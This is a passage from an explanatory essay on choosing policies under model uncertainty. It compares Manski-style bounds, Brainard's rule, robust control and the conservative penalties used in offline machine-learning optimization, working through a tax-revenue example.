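Ben-Michael and colleagues use explicit assumptions to limit the possible models, then choose the new rule that does best under the least favourable model that remains. The new rule therefore departs from the old one only where the evidence supports it. In their bail example, if a violent crime is treated as not too harmful, the method safely classifies more people as low risk. If it is treated as very harmful, the method keeps the existing score. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the overall bail recommendation.

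This gives a statistical limit on the chance of doing worse than the existing rule, if the assumptions about the models hold. It also treats the existing rule as a safe choice. That is reasonable for a court whose cases change little from year to year, but in a new pandemic the effects of the old policy have to be extrapolated too.

### Are honest bounds too wide to use?

Many economists find bounds frustrating. A government that asks how much an 80 percent tax would raise learns little from a range of 35 percent less to 61 percent more, and it still has to set a tax rate. Bounds also don't show which values within the range are more likely, although most economists would consider an elasticity of 0.3 much more likely than one of 1.

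The complaint is fair, but a single number is just as uncertain without showing it. The constant curve's prediction of +38 percent is more precise only because the modeller has assumed the curve's shape. Any good argument for that shape belongs among the stated assumptions, where others can dispute it.

A decision doesn't always need narrow bounds. In the earlier example, a taxpayer with an income of 100 could move half of it into a form taxed at 20 percent, at an unknown cost of at least 12.5. At a tax rate of 80 percent, the government collects 50 if the taxpayer does this and 80 otherwise, both more than the 45 it collects now. At a rate of 50 percent, it collects either 35 or 50, so revenue could fall. The bounds are twice as wide at 80 percent, but of the two rates, only that one is certain to raise revenue, assuming people work the same amount at every rate.

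When the bounds don't identify the best policy, Manski recommends first discarding any policy that is inferior whatever people's preferences are, then choosing among the rest by an explicit criterion, such as picking the policy with the best worst case. He adds that a government that can't predict revenue can't guarantee a balanced budget. Simulated planners avoid this problem because they return exactly what they collect.

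Newer work tries to show how much the data contribute to an estimate. *Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025) estimates an average response while letting individuals differ, then compares the estimates with versions that a statistical penalty has pulled towards zero. If the penalty changes an estimate a lot, the data contained little information about it. This check is easy to run and lets a modeller keep point estimates, but it applies to the existing data, not to an untried tax.

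Better data can narrow the bounds more convincingly than stronger assumptions. Suppose 70% of people who keep 5 an hour after tax have a job, and 50% of people who keep 3 do. If everyone works either full time or not at all, and the two groups have the same preferences, then between 50% and 70% would work if they kept 4. Without data on the group that keeps 3, the lower bound would be zero.

Manski suggests that governments could randomly assign people to different tax schedules, as American experiments with a negative income tax did in the 1970s, and that researchers could follow the same people through several tax changes. He also suggests asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations. Such questions can cover tax rates that no government has tried, although people may misjudge their own behaviour. Researchers could test how well people predict their behaviour by asking them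 before an ordinary reform and comparing their answers with what they then do.

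## Penalizing gains that the evidence does not support

A range of possible effects is honest, but a planner needs a single number for each policy before it can choose between them. One way to produce that number without hiding the uncertainty is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted benefit:

score = predicted welfare − weight × uncertainty

A planner can penalize uncertain gains by subtracting a weight times the uncertainty from each policy's predicted welfare. The uncertainty could be the standard deviation of several models' predictions. The modeller chooses the weight, which sets how much predicted welfare the planner gives up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. With a weight of zero, the planner maximizes predicted welfare alone. Economists and computer scientists have both developed versions of this formula, but they disagree about whether a planner needs the penalty.

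### Brainard's rule

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should choose differently from one who knows. Suppose the outcome is b × u, where u is the dose of the policy and b is the effect of one unit. The policymaker has a target and wants to keep the expected squared miss small. If b has mean m and standard deviation s, then

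expected squared miss = (m × u − target)² + s² × u²

The first term is the average miss. The second is the spread of outcomes, which grows with the dose because the policymaker multiplies an uncertain number by u. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best dose:

u = m × target / (m² + s²)

For example, suppose a government wants to raise output by 2 percent, and each unit of spending raises output by 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effect were certain, the government would spend 2 units. Under Brainard's rule, it spends 1 × 2 / (1 + 0.25), or 1.6 units. It expects to fall short of its target by 0.4 percentage points, but its expected squared miss is 0.8, compared with 1 if it spent 2 units.

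Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, expresses the best policy change when its effect is uncertain as a fraction of the best change when the effect is known. The fraction is 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. When v is 0.5, the policymaker makes 80 percent of the full change, and when v is 1, half of it.

The penalty in this rule is the variance s² × u², with a weight of 1. The weight follows from the goal of minimizing squared misses from a target, so nobody has to choose it. A planner that maximizes revenue has no target to miss, so it can't get the penalty or the weight from this rule.

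Martin also explains that uncertainty affects the choice only if it changes with the policy. If output moves up and down for reasons unrelated to the spending, the expected miss is larger by the same amount for every dose, so the best dose is still 2 units.

Caution can also mean acting more slowly without doing less in total. In Martin's simplest model, a central bank with a v of 0.5 removes 80 percent of an inflation shock in the first period, then 80 percent of what remains, and so on. If the shock would otherwise last forever, the bank's real interest rate responses of 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on add up to 1, the same total as for a bank that knows the effect of its policy. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes staff work on whether this kind of uncertainty justifies slower and smoother interest rate changes.

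### When uncertainty calls for more action

Under Brainard's rule, a small policy change is safe because the uncertainty is about the policy's own effect. Sometimes the uncertainty is about what would happen without the policy. Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) showed that a central bank may do best to respond more aggressively when it is unsure how persistent inflation is, while uncertainty about other parameters makes the best response weaker.

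Suppose that on average 80 percent of any excess inflation carries over to the next year. If the carry-over is certain to be 80 percent, one point of excess inflation that the bank tolerates now leads to a squared miss of 0.8², or 0.64, a year later. If the carry-over is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the expected squared miss is 0.8² + 0.4², or 0.8. This is a quarter larger, so the bank has a reason to raise rates further now, even if that reduces output somewhat.

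*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this result to a 1979 article by Roger Craine and lists later confirmations in more complex models. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) applied the result in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*. They estimated a DSGE model of the euro area and derived an interest rate path for the European Central Bank that insures against inflation lasting longer than expected. When the bank is very unsure how wages, profits and prices develop, this path raises rates earlier.

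A penalty on the size of an intervention would have pushed the bank the wrong way. The planner has to measure uncertainty about the outcome under every option, including doing nothing.

### Expected welfare without a penalty

Kasy (2018), in *Optimal taxation and insurance using machine learning*, accounts for uncertainty without subtracting a penalty for it. He uses a Gaussian process, the same tool that emulators use, to describe what the policymaker believes about people's response before seeing data. The policymaker then updates these beliefs with the data, averages welfare over all the response curves that remain possible, weighted by their probability, and picks the policy with the highest average.

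Kasy applied this to the RAND health insurance experiment, which insured more than 5,800 Americans between 1974 and 1981 and randomly assigned the share of medical costs that families paid themselves. He used the four simplest plans:

| Share paid by the patient | Average spending per person |
|---|---|
| 0% | $2,174 |
| 25% | $1,580 |
| 50% | $1,634 |
| 95% | $1,639 |

Spending hardly depends on the patient's share until care is free. The usual method reduces this pattern to one elasticity, about 0.5, and puts it into a formula. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to a sick person as to the insurer, which Kasy assumes for illustration, then

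share paid by the insurer = 1 / (1 + 0.5 / (1.5 − 1)) = 50%

The patient therefore pays the other 50 percent. Kasy's method lets the response vary along the curve and puts the patient's share at 18 percent. He estimates that choosing 50 percent instead would reduce welfare by $98 per person.

He uses decision theory to argue against a separate penalty. Any decision rule that no other rule beats in every circumstance is equivalent to maximizing expected welfare under some prior beliefs. On this view, someone who has already averaged over everything that could happen has no reason to subtract more for uncertainty.

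This argument is sound if the policymaker trusts the prior beliefs. In the health experiment, those beliefs mattered little, because the best plan lies between two that people had used. Kasy also repeated the estimate without one of the plans, and the result changed by much less than its margin of error.

The prior matters much more beyond the data. Kasy's prior pulls the estimate towards a straight line. In the three-curve example, a straight line through income at tax rates of 25 and 45 percent predicts that an 80 percent tax would raise 53 percent more revenue than a 45 percent tax. On that line revenue still rises at a 100 percent tax, so a planner interested only in revenue would choose 100 percent. The method would give a wide margin of error that far from the data, but the margin doesn't affect the choice of policy. Kasy notes that assumptions about the shape of the response matter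 most when the best policy lies near or outside the edge of the data.

### Robust control

Other economists drop the assumption that the policymaker trusts a single set of probabilities. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, a decision maker has an approximate model but fears that the data come from a somewhat different one. The standard approach is to treat this as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an imaginary opponent picks the model under which that policy does worst.

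Without a limit, the opponent would always choose a catastrophe. Hansen and colleagues limit it by relative entropy, a measure of how easily data could tell two models apart. If the approximate model gives each outcome a probability p and the opponent's model gives it a probability q, relative entropy is the sum of q × ln(q / p) over all outcomes. In one version of the game, the opponent pays a price θ for each unit of relative entropy:

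score = the lowest value, over all choices of q, of (average welfare under q + θ × relative entropy)

If θ is very large, the opponent hardly changes the model, and the score is close to expected welfare. If θ is close to zero, only the worst case counts. For large θ the score is approximately

mean welfare − variance / (2θ)

which is the penalized objective, with the variance as the measure of uncertainty and 1/(2θ) as the weight. The penalty is then the price of distrusting one's own probabilities, and no target is needed to justify it.

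The opponent cannot introduce an outcome that the approximate model rules out, because if p is zero for that outcome, any positive q makes the relative entropy infinite, and no finite θ makes that worthwhile. Robust control therefore protects against wrong probabilities but not against a response that the modeller never included.

### The penalized tax example

The three-curve example shows the effect of the weight. The planner can choose a tax of 60, 70 or 80 percent, and the table gives the predicted change in revenue compared with a 45 percent tax. Each curve counts equally. The score is the mean minus the weight times the standard deviation. The highest score for each weight is in bold.

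| New tax rate | Constant | Fading | Growing | Mean | Standard deviation | Score, weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +23.1 | +25.8 | +19.6 | 22.8 | 2.6 | 22.8 | 20.3 | **17.7** |
| 70% | +33.7 | +41.2 | +22.1 | 32.3 | 7.9 | 32.3 | **24.4** | 16.6 |
| 80% | +38.1 | +55.2 | +6.9 | 33.4 | 20.0 | **33.4** | 13.4 | −6.7 |

The planner picks a rate of 80 percent with a weight of 0, 70 percent with a weight of 1, and 60 percent with a weight of 2. If it can choose any rate, it picks about 76 percent, about 69 percent, and between 64 and 65 percent, respectively.

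Raising the rate from 70 to 80 percent adds one point to the mean but 12 points to the standard deviation, so any penalty weight above about 0.09 rules out the highest rate.

The choice at a weight of 2 is harder to defend. A 70 percent tax raises more revenue than a 60 percent tax on all three curves, so nobody who believes that one of them is right should prefer 60 percent. The planner chooses 60 percent because the standard deviation counts predictions above the mean the same as predictions below it. The fading curve's high prediction at 70 percent widens the spread and so lowers the score. At 80 percent the score is negative, although all three curves predict a gain.

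A planner who considers only the worst curve avoids this mistake. The worst cases for the three rates are 19.6, 22.1 and 6.9, so the planner picks 70 percent. Robust control with a θ of 10 points gives scores of 22.5, 29.3 and 17.3, which also leads to 70 percent. At the 80 percent rate, robust control's imaginary opponent raises the probability of the growing curve from one third to 95 percent. A modeller who prefers the standard deviation can first remove every policy that does worse than some other policy on every curve, as Manski recommends.

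### Penalties for learned models

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in offline optimization, the search for a good design or decision rule using only existing records. The usual approach is to train a neural network on the records to predict how good a design is, then search for the design with the highest prediction.

The search tends to stop at designs whose value the network overestimates, even if the network's estimates are right on average. The same happens with the planner that compares 100 equally good tax schedules.

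Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the training of the network so that the search would find fewer of these errors. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Take a design from the records.
2. Change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the network's current prediction most.
3. Train the network to give a lower prediction for the resulting design and a higher one for designs in the records.
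4. In the same training step, keep the predictions for recorded designs close to their measured values.

The quantity that the training minimizes is

½ × average squared error on the records + α × (average prediction for the altered designs − average prediction for the recorded designs)

Here α is the weight. After training, the search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, as in training, so that it stays in the region where the network has been trained to make cautious predictions. If α is too large, the network rates every unfamiliar design as bad and the search never moves beyond the recorded designs.

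Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs found this way doesn't exceed their true average value. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true value never changes faster than some maximum rate, which doesn't hold when a response has a fixed cost.

The later *Design-Bench* comparison by Trabucco and colleagues shows how much the gain varies by task. The table gives normalized scores averaged over eight trials, where higher is better.

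| Task | Best recorded design | Ordinary search | Lowest prediction of five networks | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |
| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |

For the Ant robot, the ordinary search produced a design much worse than the best one in the records. For the superconductor, the conservative model achieved only about a third of the improvement the ordinary search found. Scoring each design by the lowest prediction of five networks resembles what a worst-case tax planner does. This helped with the Ant robot, but the result was still worse than the best recorded design, perhaps because networks trained on the same data make similar mistakes.

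These scores also overstate how well the methods would do for anyone who has to choose a single policy. Each method proposed 128 designs and the comparison counted only the best one, which suits a laboratory that can build 128 samples and keep one, but not a government that adopts one tax schedule.

### Penalties that build up over time

When a policy lasts for years, an error in one simulated year also changes the starting point for the next. Two methods from 2020 address this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a sequence of decisions from records. Both train several neural networks to predict what happens after each decision, and treat the predictions as unreliable where they are uncertain or differ between networks.

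MOPO, by Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues, subtracts a penalty at every step:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated error of the prediction

MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues, uses a cutoff instead. If the networks disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated run ends and the program receives a large loss.

If a planner proposed a 45 percent tax for thirty years, the early years would resemble the data and incur almost no penalty under either method. As fewer people trained for well-paid jobs, the simulated workforce would become unfamiliar. MOPO would then subtract a little more each year, so the planner might still accept the policy if its benefits were large. MOReL would accept the policy up to a threshold of unfamiliarity and reject anything beyond it. Both methods penalize unfamiliar conditions as well as unfamiliar tax rates, but they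 work only if there are several models of the workforce and their predictions diverge when conditions are unfamiliar.

Both methods did well on simulated robots, but later work raised doubts about why. Anya Sims and colleagues reported in 2024 that popular methods of this type failed when the researchers replaced the learned model with a perfect one. The programs simulate only a few steps at a time, so they never learn the true value of the situations in which these short runs end and can greatly overestimate it. A penalty may therefore help partly by keeping programs away from such situations and partly by protecting them against model errors, so success on robot tasks is weaker evidence that the same penalty would correct for errors in a tax simulator.

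### Uses in economic policy

Monetary policy has the longest tradition of such methods, from Brainard's rule to the robust interest rate path for the European Central Bank. These applications concern one instrument that central banks move often, and the interest rate path is a research result, not a decision by the bank. Kasy's method has a worked application to health insurance but contains no penalty. The closest example in public administration is the bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which relies on a worst case instead of a penalty.

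The machine-learning penalties have been tested on other kinds of problems. The eight tasks in *Design-Bench* concern DNA, molecules, materials, robots and neural network design, and none is economic. Neither of the best-known learned policies, the pandemic planner and the AI Economist's tax planner, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

The pandemic study would be a good place to try this penalty. A modeller could build several versions of its simulator, including one in which people spend the federal payments and one in which the payments let them stay home while ill, and subtract a penalty from a policy's score when the versions disagree about its effects. Both learned payment totals would probably lose much of their predicted advantage, because the versions would disagree about the effects of paying far less or far more than the real total.

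### What a penalty cannot do

How well a penalty based on disagreement works depends on which models are included. If the modeller adds the fourth curve to the tax example, they choose a rate of 70 percent with a weight of 0 and 60 percent with a weight of 1. Adding this curve, which fits the data about as well as the others, changes the choice as much as raising the weight by 1 did without it. It also gives a reason to prefer 60 to 70 percent, since revenue on that curve rises by 15 percent at the 60 percent rate and by 5 percent at the 70 percent rate.

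Penalizing disagreement between models gives little protection when the models are similar. For example, three curves with constant elasticities of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26 predict gains of 39, 38 and 37 percent from an 80 percent tax, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Even a planner who subtracts twice the standard deviation from the average gain scores this tax at 36 and picks it. If none of the curves lets people emigrate or move income into a form with a lower tax, all three share the same error, and their close agreement keeps the penalty small.

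The weight is also a judgement, except in a case like Brainard's, where the goal determines it. One could try to set it from experience by leaving out the most extreme past policies, predicting their effects, and measuring the prediction errors in standard deviations. But the result depends on the model. In O'Hagan's friction example, the error in the model's own standard deviations almost tripled as data accumulated, so a weight based on the smallest dataset would have been far too low for the largest. A breakdown value requires no weight, but it leaves the decision to a person.

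The right weight also depends on which mistake is worse. If the constant curve is true, a weight of 1 leads to 4 points less revenue than the 80 percent tax, and a weight of 2 leads to 15 points less. If the fading curve is true, the losses are 14 and 29 points. If the growing curve is true, revenue is 15 points higher than under the 80 percent tax with a weight of 1, and 13 points higher with a weight of 2.

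Caution sacrifices little when past policy was already good. In Rawat's pricing simulation, imitating the shop's past prices earned only about 3 percent less than the best possible return. Nobody knows in advance whether a country's past taxes were that close to the best, and if they were far from it, a heavy penalty on unsupported gains keeps them in place.

### Distance from current law

An uncertainty penalty is easy to confuse with a penalty for changing the law, which would be simpler to compute:

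score = predicted welfare − weight × size of the change from current policy

A penalty for change and a penalty for uncertainty can differ sharply. Suppose the current tax is 45 percent and the data include years with a 25 percent tax. Cutting the rate to 25 percent and raising it to 65 percent are both changes of 20 points, so the penalty for change is the same for both. But all three curves pass through the same points at 25 and 45 percent, so they all predict that the cut would reduce revenue by 40 percent. For the increase, they predict revenue gains ranging from 22 to 34 percent. The uncertainty penalty therefore applies only to the increase.

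A penalty on change, rather than on uncertainty, can wrongly favour a current policy that is itself untested. Northern Ireland's heating subsidy was in force from 2012, but its full effects took years to appear. A planner that penalized change would have favoured keeping it. Penalizing uncertainty instead would have given the planner a reason to switch to the tiered tariffs that Britain had already used.

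Changing a tax would have costs even if the effects of the new tax were known exactly. Firms must reprogram payrolls, people who bought a house or chose a career under the old rules can lose money, and frequent changes make all rules less credible. A modeller can include these costs in predicted welfare, with evidence about their size.
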